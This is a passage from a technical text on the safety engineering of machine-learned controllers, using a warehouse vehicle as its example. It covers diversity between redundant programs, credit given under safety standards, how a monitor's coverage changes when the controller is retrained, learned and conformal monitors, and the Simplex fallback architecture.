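| 0.1% of demands have difficulty 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | None |

Testing only one program cannot distinguish the three rows. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible demands and four possible programs, in which a single program fails with probability 0.0058. Both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.000034 if their failures were independent, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

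Majority voting can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on a demand, at least two of three randomly chosen programs will fail on it with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. Similarly, if a scene misleads most driving policies, a majority vote of three is slightly more likely to wrongly drive on than one policy alone.

### Forcing the channels to differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, such as different languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability of joint failure becomes

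E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens if the demands that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. The pair then fails together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends this result to hardware, where the equivalent of difficulty is how a component's failure probability varies with its operating environment.

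Suppose that methods A and B each fail only on a particular group of demands, with probability 0.1, and that each group makes up 1% of all demands. The pair's failure probability depends on how much the groups overlap. It is 10⁻⁴ if the groups are identical, 10⁻⁵ if they share a tenth of their demands, and zero if they share none.

On the warehouse vehicle, the policy's cameras are poor at distinguishing grey overalls from a grey pallet, but the laser scanner measures them without difficulty. The scanner misses a load above its plane, which the cameras may see. These differences lower the covariance between the two sensors' failures. Glossy film can defeat both sensors, which raises the covariance, so using different physics doesn't by itself make their failures independent.

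### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is a 1980s experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

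Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison had limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared faults. Experience did not prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several.

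Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues add that the average hides great variation, and that some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A company that builds one system gets one particular set, so an average over all possible sets gives it little assurance.

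The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed a stricter form of the method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. He and his former students argued that the experiment had used a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They cited their own study of six programs, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

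Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, whose development method was close to UCLA's. The average failure rate fell from 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for three, but the failures were again not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reported this result.

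The reply is a good answer to the claim that a stricter process would restore independence, but it does not show how much a better process might reduce the dependence. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

Cost kept the method rare for decades. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs cheap enough for people to start experimenting with many programs written to one specification. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a hundred programs from one language model are all draws from a single population. If that model tends to omit the 180-degree case, many of the programs probably will too.

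### Diversity between trained models

Two policies trained on the same data are likely to have difficulty with the same demands. If the data contains few kneeling workers in grey, neither policy may learn to stop for them. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes a form of N-version programming in which developers train several models independently so that they are unlikely to make errors on the same test cases. Independent training does not establish that, because the same cases can be difficult for every model, as they were for programs written by separate teams.

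The report also lists methods for making redundant models more diverse but does not rank them. The table shows what each method might achieve for the warehouse vehicle.

| Diversity measure | Shared cause it could remove | Shared cause that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Different teams | One team's misunderstanding | Mistakes that most developers make |
| Separate labelling rules | A rule that omits people behind a cart | Scenes missing from the photographs |
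| Different problem formulations (finding people, finding free floor) | A failure to recognise an unusual posture | An image too dark for either task |
| Different training data | A gap in one data set | Scenes too rare to be in either |
| Different hardware | A design fault in one processor | Everything the models learned |
| Different sensors | Grey clothing against a grey background | Glossy film that misleads both sensors |
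| Different self-checks | A fault that one check overlooks | An error that neither check looks for |
| Different AI technologies | A weakness of one type of model | Errors in shared data and labels |

Different sensors and problem formulations look the most promising, because they can change which demands are hard. A policy that searches for free floor only has to detect that a kneeling worker occupies the space, not recognise the worker as a person. Using different teams looks less promising, given the shared mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Different hardware does not change what the models have learned.

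Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose using at least three learned components that either use different kinds of input or differ in their model, training data and development team. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, counts combinations of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because they are very unlikely to occur together. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest treating simultaneous wrong outputs from three learned components the same way, provided that the components work independently. But a demand that is hard for all three can make them fail together without three separate faults. Applying the hardware rule therefore first requires measuring how often the components fail together.

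### The credit that standards give

Functional safety standards give limited credit for diversity. IEC 61508 lets a designer combine two elements of the same systematic capability (SC) and claim one level more, so two SC 2 elements can support an SC 3 claim. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and a systematic fault in one alone must not defeat the safety function. The designer can use this rule only once, so adding more SC 2 elements cannot support an SC 4 claim.

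Two of the vehicle's scanners qualified for SIL 3 earlier, but under Route 1H, which covers only their hardware. Suppose the program in each scanner has SC 2. If both run the same program, one fault in it can defeat both scanners, so the pair remains at SC 2 and cannot serve a SIL 3 function. Replacing one with a scanner from another maker, with its own SC 2 program, might raise the pair to SC 3.

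A gain of one level is modest but seems reasonable. Neighbouring SILs differ by a factor of ten in their permitted failure rates, and a second program reduced the probability of failure by the same factor in the example where hard demands had a difficulty of 0.1. The comparison is rough because systematic capability is not a failure rate. Two learned policies would gain nothing from the rule, since neither has a systematic capability to raise.

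ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. ASIL decomposition lets a designer split one demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent elements with lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one ASIL C and one ASIL A, or one ASIL D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. The last option is attractive for pairing a learned controller with a simpler protective channel.

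Decomposition allows less strict development methods for each element, but the targets for random hardware failures still apply to the original safety goal. An ASIL D goal split into two ASIL B requirements must still meet the ASIL D limit on these failures. Designers must also analyse common causes and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other's. Two copies of the same software generally do not qualify as independent.

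Morikawa and Matsubara know of no other way to lower the level of a redundant learned component once the hazard analysis has set it. They conclude that each component may need measures against systematic failures at the original level. Even if decomposition into two ASIL B requirements succeeded, each learned channel could hardly meet the resulting software requirements.

Aircraft makers have reached different conclusions about the value of diversity. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not rely on it. Boeing rejected diverse software for the 777 because isolating the teams would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. In the warehouse, isolating the two teams might likewise keep them from copying each other's coding errors,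 but it might also keep them from discovering that neither has considered a wet floor.

### What two learned channels could offer as evidence

A developer could begin by listing what the channels share: photographs, labels, pretrained networks, simulators, test scenes and the people who decided what counts as a mistake. Each shared item could make the channels fail together. A short list is encouraging, but the developer also needs to measure failures, because in Eckhardt and Lee's model programs that share none of these items still fail together.

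The difficulty θ(x) is easier to estimate for learned channels than for conventional programs. Littlewood and colleagues consider it practically impossible to estimate for a new project, since that would take many separately developed programs, but a developer can train many policies automatically. Suppose the warehouse developer trains 20 policies on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point, and 18 of them fail when a worker in grey kneels beside a grey pallet. The estimated difficulty of that scene is then 0.9.

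In the first warehouse, that scene accounts for 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter with the present policy. Adding a second policy trained on the same photographs would reduce this only to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Adding one trained on thermal images would reduce it to about 10⁻⁵ if one in 20 such policies failed on the scene. These numbers are illustrative, and 20 policies give only a rough estimate. The method also measures only the variation due to the starting point and works only for scenes that someone has thought to test.

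The developer could instead test the finished pair and count joint failures. To claim with 95% confidence that the pair fails at most 10⁻⁶ times per demand, the developer would need about 3 million demands with no joint failure. At one demand every ten minutes, that would take one vehicle 57 years, or a fleet of 100 about seven months. Testing each channel separately to 10⁻³ would take only about 3,000 demands per channel, but the developer could not multiply the results without already knowing that the channels fail independently.

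Records from normal operation can miss mistakes that both policies make. If one policy commands a stop and the other doesn't, the computer can log the disagreement, and an engineer can find out which was wrong. If both drive towards the worker, the log shows nothing unusual because they agree. A low rate of disagreement could therefore mean that both policies are rarely wrong or that they make the same mistakes. To tell which, the developer needs a separate reference, such as a person who reviews a sample of encounters or a sensor that neither policy uses.

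TR 5469 suggests using simulation, alongside other verification and validation, to show that redundant networks have no common cause failures. A simulator can supply 3 million demands quickly and record the correct response to each. But the simulator can also be a common cause. If its designers gave every pallet a matt surface, the tests would include no glossy film, and a perfect result would not show how the pair of policies handles it.

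Retraining can also invalidate earlier measurements of how often the two policies fail together. Suppose the policies were first trained on different photographs, and the developer then retrains both every month on the same new images from the fleet. Each policy might improve while the two become more alike, so the developer would have to measure their joint failures again after every update.

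## How much a monitor catches, and why it depends on the controller

A monitor such as the warehouse scanner only has to stop the vehicle when the policy brings it too close to something, whereas a second policy would have to drive it. To know how much protection the monitor adds, the developer needs its coverage, the share of the policy's hazardous actions that it detects and stops in time. Retraining the policy can change this share, even if the scanner stays the same.

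### Several meanings of coverage

If a controller would cause 50 collisions without a monitor and the monitor prevents 40 of them, the monitor's coverage is 80%. Diagnostic coverage, which was 83% for the vehicle's scanner, concerns failures of the device's own components, not hazardous actions by the controller. A scanner with a flawless self-test could have nearly 100% diagnostic coverage and still miss every load that juts out above its scanning plane.

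Definitions of coverage also differ on whether detection alone is enough. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, count a failure as covered when a checker flags it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, count it only if the monitor also prevents the accident. When the warehouse monitor commands a stop 1.6 m from a worker on a wet floor, it detects the danger, but the vehicle still hits her. Only the stricter definition counts this as a miss, so it is the better one for safety.

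Researchers who study models that can decline to answer use "coverage" in almost the opposite sense. They mean the share of inputs on which the monitor does not step in, as Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. A monitor with 99% coverage in this sense steps in on only 1% of inputs.

### The tempting formula

Coverage gives a simple formula for the accident rate:

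accident rate = rate of hazardous actions × (1 − coverage)

The formula is correct if both factors describe the same controller in the same conditions. Coverage measured on one version of the controller may not apply to later versions, though it is tempting to reuse it.

Terrosi and colleagues explain the appeal of testing the two factors separately. As with a pair of redundant policies, this takes thousands of tests, while measuring the accident rate directly takes millions. After each retraining, the developer would repeat only the tests of the controller.

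The shortcut fails if retraining changes which hazardous actions remain. Suppose a controller would cause 100 accidents in a year without its monitor. The monitor can prevent 90 of them, and the other 10 are of a kind it always misses. Retraining then removes 80 of the 90 that the monitor would have prevented anyway. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the warehouse vehicle.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
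|---|---|---|
| Accidents without the monitor | 100 | 20 |
| Accidents the monitor prevents | 90 | 10 |
| Coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Accidents with the monitor | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents predicted from the old coverage | 10 | 2 |

Although the controller alone is five times safer, the system as a whole is no safer. A developer who assumes the monitor still has its old coverage will predict two accidents instead of the actual ten.

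Ordinary development practice could easily have this effect. If engineers collect new training examples from scenes where the monitor stopped the vehicle, the policy will improve most in situations the monitor already handles. Terrosi and colleagues list this possibility as a question for further research.

### Popov and Strigini's model

Popov and Strigini call an arrangement asymmetric if one component, the primary, does the work and another, the checker, looks for its errors. They observe that N-version programming has been very controversial, while most engineers accept checkers as obviously good practice. One likely reason is that a checker is usually simpler than the primary and works differently, so people expect the two to fail on different occasions. A similar intuition once led people to expect separately written programs to fail independently.

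Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that must calculate sin(x) to within 5%. A simple checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1 or clearly greater than x. At x = 1.2, the correct result is about 0.93. The checker would catch a faulty program that outputs 1.3, but not one that outputs 0.5. If these are the programs' only faults, the checker's coverage is 100% for the first program and zero for the second. They conclude that a checker's coverage cannot be defined without assuming a primary (the program being checked) or a population of possible primaries.

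Their model extends the one that Eckhardt and Lee devised for redundant programs. For a demand x, let θ(x) be the probability that the primary fails, and let C(x) be the probability that the checker catches the failure if it occurs. The probability of an undetected failure on x is θ(x)(1 − C(x)). Averaged over all demands, this becomes

P(undetected failure) = E[θ](1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C)

The first term on the right is the naive formula with the checker's coverage averaged across demands. The covariance corrects it if the primary tends to fail on demands where the checker's coverage is higher or lower than average.

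Suppose a controller meets two equally common kinds of scene, bright and dim. Its monitor catches 90% of hazardous actions in bright scenes and 50% in dim ones, an average of 70%. The controller acts hazardously in 0.1% of bright scenes and 0.9% of dim ones, an average of 0.5%. Multiplying the averages gives an accident probability of 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.15%. The true figure is half of 0.001 × 0.1 plus half of 0.009 × 0.5, or 0.23%, because the controller acts hazardously mostly where the monitor is weak. If another version of the controller had these two hazard rates swapped, its average would be the same but the true figure would be 0.07%. Multiplying the averages can therefore give a result that is too low or too high, so the developer cannot treat it as an upper limit.

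Retraining can also change C(x) for a single scene, because the monitor's success depends on what the controller does wrong. One version of a policy might drive straight at a worker, which gives the scanner plenty of time to detect her. A later version might pass her at first and then turn sharply towards her, which leaves too little room to stop.

Popov and Strigini identify one kind of improvement that cannot make the system worse. The new primary must succeed on every demand that the old one handled correctly, and on at least one that it failed. A programmer can sometimes show this for a small repair, but can hardly do so for a retrained network.

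Some coverage estimates do carry over to new conditions. To measure how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation than it will receive in use. If the radiation has the same mix of particles and the same distribution in space, it causes more frequent faults of the same kinds, so the measured coverage should still apply. The estimate could be wrong if the beam is so strong that a second fault occurs before the computer has dealt with the first.

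Deliberately inserted software errors provide much weaker evidence. A developer could corrupt a policy's commands at random and count how many of the resulting hazards the monitor stops, but real training mistakes may be quite different. Popov and Strigini doubt that such tests can even rank competing products reliably, but consider them useful for finding bugs in the checking mechanisms.

### Five versions of a simulated driver

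Terrosi and colleagues tested whether coverage changes this way as a controller learns. They trained a neural network to drive a car, from sensor data to motion control, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They saved the network at five stages of training, which they called checkpoints 1 to 5.

Their monitor resembled the one on the warehouse vehicle. It contained no machine learning and used a lidar, which the driving network did not use. It compared two successive lidar measurements to track objects and estimate their speed relative to the car, and it triggered an emergency stop if the braking distance left too little room.

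Each checkpoint drove through the same 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes with different starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Coverage is hard to measure in normal driving, because once a monitor has stopped a car, nobody can be certain that it would otherwise have crashed. Terrosi and colleagues solved this by running every trip twice:

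1. The network drove without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination, and the simulator recorded every action.
2. The simulator replayed the same actions with the monitor running. Before the last two seconds, it only recorded the monitor's alerts.
3. In the last two seconds before a recorded crash, the monitor could brake. If the car did not crash, the researchers counted a successful intervention.

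They chose two seconds to allow for reaction time and braking from the car's top speed of 50 km/h.

Without the monitor at the default traffic level, the crash rate fell from 0.95 per kilometre at checkpoint 1 to 0.29 at checkpoint 5. The improvement was uneven, and checkpoint 2 had the second-lowest rate. The table compares the two best checkpoints, with crash rates per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crash rate without monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Coverage, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Crash rate with monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Change with monitor |
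|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

At every traffic level, the later network crashed less often than the earlier one when neither had the monitor, but more often when both did. The contrast was greatest with twice the vehicles, where the later network crashed 26% less often without the monitor and 18% more often with it.

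In that traffic, extra training reduced the crashes that the monitor could prevent from about 517 to 306 per 1,000 km, but increased those it could not prevent from about 173 to 204.

A developer who had measured coverage at checkpoint 2 and reused it for checkpoint 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

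The 4% increase in default traffic could be due to chance, since each level had only 600 trips. The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is much harder to explain by chance. The monitor made every version of the driver safer. With the monitor, checkpoint 5 crashed 45% less often than checkpoint 1 in default traffic, so the results don't justify driving without a monitor or stopping training.

Terrosi and colleagues state two limits. First, their driver was immature, and even checkpoint 5 alone crashed about once every 3.4 km, so the numbers do not carry over to real cars. They offer the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Second, the monitor could not cause a crash in the test. In real traffic, a needless emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision, and a network that learned bolder manoeuvres might provoke more such stops. No replication with a more mature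 driver seems to have appeared since.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and monitor together whenever the learned component changes. Repeating this assessment is expensive. A monitor proven to stop every hazardous action within stated limits would not need a coverage estimate, but many monitors for learned perception are themselves learned and have no such proof.

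### Monitors that are themselves learned

A laser scanner can detect an obstacle, but it cannot detect that a camera network has misclassified a person as a pallet. So developers also use learned monitors, which check for signs that a network's output may be wrong. Three common types are out-of-distribution detectors, uncertainty estimates and learned safety filters.

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data, such as an image affected by fog or a faulty camera. As with the stock-ordering agent, unfamiliarity is not the same as danger, which Ferreira and colleagues also stress. If the detector classes a photograph as familiar but the network gives the wrong output for it, the detector raises no alarm.

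An experiment by Guérin and colleagues shows how weak the connection can be. They trained a small network to sort photographs into ten categories, then tested two simple detectors on images, some with altered brightness. Both detectors rejected images whose features looked unusual, but one used the network's own internal features and the other used features from a separate network.

| Detector | Share of the network's wrong answers it rejected | Share of its correct answers it rejected |
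|---|---|---|
| Network's own features | 23% | 23% |
| Features from a separate network | 57% | 45% |

These percentages follow from the published safety and availability scores. The detector that used the network's own features found no more mistakes than rejecting 23% of the images at random would have, so a detector can raise many alarms without adding much protection. The result does not show what a good detector could achieve, because Guérin and colleagues were comparing ways to evaluate monitors and did not try to build the best ones.

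An uncertainty estimate is a probability that the model attaches to its own output, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the model's confidence is low. This works badly when the model is confidently wrong. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a driving network that has no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network cannot classify it correctly, but it may still assign the dog to a known category with high confidence.

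Developers can reduce overconfidence by calibrating the probabilities, so that about 10% of actions with a predicted collision risk of 10% end in a collision. But calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If 2% of all actions cause collisions, a model that predicts a risk of 2% for every action is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish a dangerous action from a safe one.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that predicts the risk of several possible robot actions before choosing one. Adding calibration to the training cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.5 without reducing the model's ability to distinguish risky actions. In simulation, the full system reduced the share of collisions that the predictions missed from 21% to 14%. Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, do not rely on these predictions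 for any guarantee. A separate rule-based shield rejects forbidden actions, and the learned scores only rank the actions that the shield allows.

A learned safety filter changes or replaces a controller's commands. It usually relies on a second network that predicts how much harm an action could cause. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained such a filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The filter leaves an action alone if the predicted harm is acceptable and otherwise looks for a small correction. If no action appears safe, it tries to minimise the harm. For example, the robot learned to fall away from a nearby person when pushed hard.

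In a simulated walking test, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of its performance without the filter. But the filter cannot independently detect errors in its harm predictions, so if the second network rates a dangerous action as safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the network's output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. They prove that an ideal filter would give the best performance that safety allows, but state that this guarantees nothing about the learned filter they deployed.

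The 99.95% safety rate is also specific to one combination of policy and filter. Zhang and colleagues trained the walking policy with the filter in place, so the policy could adapt to the filter's corrections. Another policy might propose actions that were rare in the filter's training, which could change the safety rate considerably.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Coverage on its own rewards monitors that stop too often. A monitor that never let a vehicle move would have a coverage of 100%. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose three measures, each an average over the situations the system is expected to meet:

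- Safety gain is the system's safety score with the monitor minus its score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score that perfect perception would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the system's mission score without the monitor minus its score with it.

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If the scores simply count accidents, coverage is the safety gain divided by that sum.

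Suppose a controller makes 1,000 simulated trips without a monitor, of which 20 end in a collision and 980 succeed. A trip scores 1 for safety if it has no collision, and 1 for the mission if it reaches its destination. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare three monitors on the same trips.

| Monitor | Collisions prevented | Successful trips stopped | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage |
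|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50% |
| Cautious | 15 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 75% |
| Always stops | 20 | 980 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.980 | 100% |

The cautious monitor prevents five more collisions than the permissive one but stops 90 more trips that would have succeeded. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the collisions are and how disruptive the stops are. The safety gain can also be negative. If the permissive monitor's needless stops caused 12 new collisions, its safety gain would fall from 0.010 to −0.002.

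A monitor's score depends heavily on what developers count as a hazard. Guérin and colleagues simulated a car that uses a neural network on camera images to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The car's monitor stopped it if the image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly between frames. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and evaluated the same monitor in two ways.

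| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the camera network | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first evaluation, the monitor handled about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. In the second, it prevented only half the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80 percentage points. The downside was larger in the second because a false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, while in the first it affected only a single image. Accidents occurred in about 15% of the runs, or roughly eight, so the estimate that the monitor prevented half of them is rough.

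False alarms can directly reduce safety, for example when a drone must make an emergency landing. Guérin and colleagues tested a monitor that checks possible landing areas for roads and buildings. It rejected about 80% of the unsafe areas but removed only about a third of the hazard when they compared where the drone would actually land. If the monitor wrongly rejects a safe area, there may be no other in view, and the drone may have to open its parachute wherever it is.

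### What a conformal guarantee promises

Some learned monitors have a statistical guarantee from conformal prediction, a method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a monitor gives each robot run an alarm score. The developer sorts the scores of 99 successful runs from lowest to highest and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th. Another successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so its chance of causing a false alarm is at most 5%.

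This reasoning does not require the monitor to be accurate, but it requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of any set of results. The assumption is reasonable for separate runs of one policy in unchanged surroundings. It fails if the developer retrains the policy after collecting the scores, or if the robot moves to a darker building.

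The guarantee may also cover false alarms rather than missed failures. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) discusses SAFE, a detector that predicts when a robot is about to fail at a task. Conformal calibration limits SAFE's false alarms on successful runs, but it does not guarantee that SAFE will detect a failure or that stopping the robot will be safe. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet the same limit. Limiting missed failures in this way would require calibrating on failed runs, and a good controller produces few of them.

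*Who Improves the Robot?* adds that recalibration needs evidence from the updated system. If a developer raises the alarm threshold just because a new policy triggers too many interventions, the drop in alarms can hide a decline in safety.

Standard conformal prediction also does not suit the successive moments of a single trip, because each moment depends on the one before it. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a version that adjusts itself during operation. A learned function gives each action a safety value, with higher values meaning safer, and the filter repeats four steps:

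1. It predicts the safety value of the action that the policy proposes and subtracts a margin for error.
2. If the result is too low, a learned backup policy takes control.
3. After the action, it uses the new observation to recalculate the value, and records an error if the earlier prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin.
4. It enlarges the margin after an error and gradually reduces it when there are none.

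The last step uses the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run error rate the developer will accept, αₜ is the rate the filter currently uses to set its margin, and λ controls how quickly αₜ adjusts. The term errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Over a long enough period, the share of errors approaches α, even if the data are not exchangeable.

The share of errors is guaranteed to be close to α only over a long run. After T steps, it can differ from α by up to (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(Tλ), where α₁ is the starting value of αₜ. If α and α₁ are both 5% and λ is 0.01, the maximum difference is 96/T. After 1,000 steps, the share of errors could still be as high as 14.6%. It takes 9,600 steps, or 16 minutes at ten decisions a second, to guarantee that it is no higher than 6%.

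An average also allows errors to cluster. With the same settings, about three minutes without an error could reduce the margin so far that roughly 100 errors might follow in a row, over about ten seconds. A vehicle can hit someone in much less time than that. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their result a soft safety guarantee, not a hard one.

The guarantee also covers only the learned safety value, not actual safety. The prediction and the later check use the same learned function, so if the filter mistook a kneeling worker for part of a pallet at every step until contact, its predictions would agree with its checks and it would record no error. The method does not certify that the backup policy is safe either. In simulations of a car and a robot, the filter allowed fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike those in training. These results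 are useful evidence, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

### What a coverage figure must state

A coverage figure is usable only if it is reported with the controller version. In the driving experiment, the same monitor in the same traffic had a coverage of 0.76 with one version of the network and 0.57 with another. After retraining, the developer must either measure coverage again or measure the accident rate of the controller and monitor together.

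The figure also needs an operating profile that includes the vehicle's condition, because a monitor can lose coverage even if the controller stays the same. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that compares the distance to an obstacle with a braking distance of mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If wear reduces the braking force by a fifth, the braking distance grows by a quarter, but the shield will keep using the old force until someone updates it. The paper proposes linking the shield to the engineers' models of the vehicle, so that a change in mass or braking force updates the shield automatically, provided someone records the change.

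The developer must then define the hazard and say what counts as stopping it. "Detected 90% of perception errors" and "prevented 90% of collisions with people" are different claims, as the example of the simulated pedestrian showed. The developer should also state how the definition treats accidents that the monitor itself causes.

Finally, the coverage figure needs a confidence level, which depends on the number of hazardous actions in the test, not the distance driven. By the earlier calculation for failure-free tests, to claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the monitor must catch 299 independent hazardous actions without a miss.

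These tests take longer with better controllers because hazardous actions are rarer. If a controller acts hazardously once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100 vehicles running continuously would need about four months to produce 299 hazardous actions. A developer who retrains the controller every month could not finish the test on any one version. Simulation can produce hazardous actions faster, but it helps only if it reproduces the mistakes that this version of the controller would make in use.

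The driving experiment gives a nearly complete statement of how much the monitor catches, lacking only the confidence. With checkpoint 5 in CARLA, among 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, the monitor prevented 57% of the crashes that the network would have caused, when it could brake in the last two seconds. The network made 600 trips at that traffic level and could crash at most once on each, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is at least about four percentage points either way.

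## What a simple verified monitor and fallback can tolerate

If a monitor and fallback can handle every wrong command that any controller might give, retraining the controller cannot lower the monitor's coverage. The Simplex architecture is the best-known attempt at this. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to 1994 work by Lui Sha and others, who wanted to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems.

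### How the Simplex architecture works

A Simplex system contains a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple fallback that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. On the warehouse vehicle, these are the policy, the braking controller, and the scanner with its program. The system repeats these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
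3. The monitor tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback takes control.
5. The learned controller gets control back once the system is well within the states that the fallback can handle.

The prediction in step 2 is easy to leave out. Suppose the vehicle's program checks ten times a second, the 0.3 s reaction time excludes the wait between checks, and a worker stands 1.65 m ahead on a dry floor. A monitor that tests only the present state lets the vehicle continue at 2 m/s, because the vehicle can stop in 1.6 m. At the next check the worker is 1.45 m away, and the vehicle hits her at about 0.8 m/s. A monitor that tests the predicted next state would command the stop at 1.65 m, and the vehicle would stop 5 cm short of her.

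### Three patterns for guarding a learned controller

Simplex is an example of one of the three patterns in clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469. Designers can use one pattern alone or combine several.

| Pattern | What happens to a bad command | What has to be right | Example on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup with switching | A detector rejects it and a backup built without AI takes over | The detector, the switch and the backup | The scanner monitor and the braking controller |
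| Supervision within limits | A supervisor changes it to the nearest allowed command | The limits and the model behind them | A speed limit that falls as a worker gets closer |
| Redundancy with voting | Other learned components outvote it | Most of the components, on each input | Three policies that vote on whether to stop |

Voting is the only one of the three patterns that needs no verified component, but it gives little protection on inputs that are hard for most of the policies. TR 5469 allows the detector to be learned, but developers must then justify its independence from the controller it checks.

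ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with complex functions, uses the backup pattern and calls it "run-time assurance". A monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch passes control to a recovery function if the complex function would take the aircraft outside set limits. Recovery is harder here than in the warehouse, because the recovery function must keep the aircraft flying.

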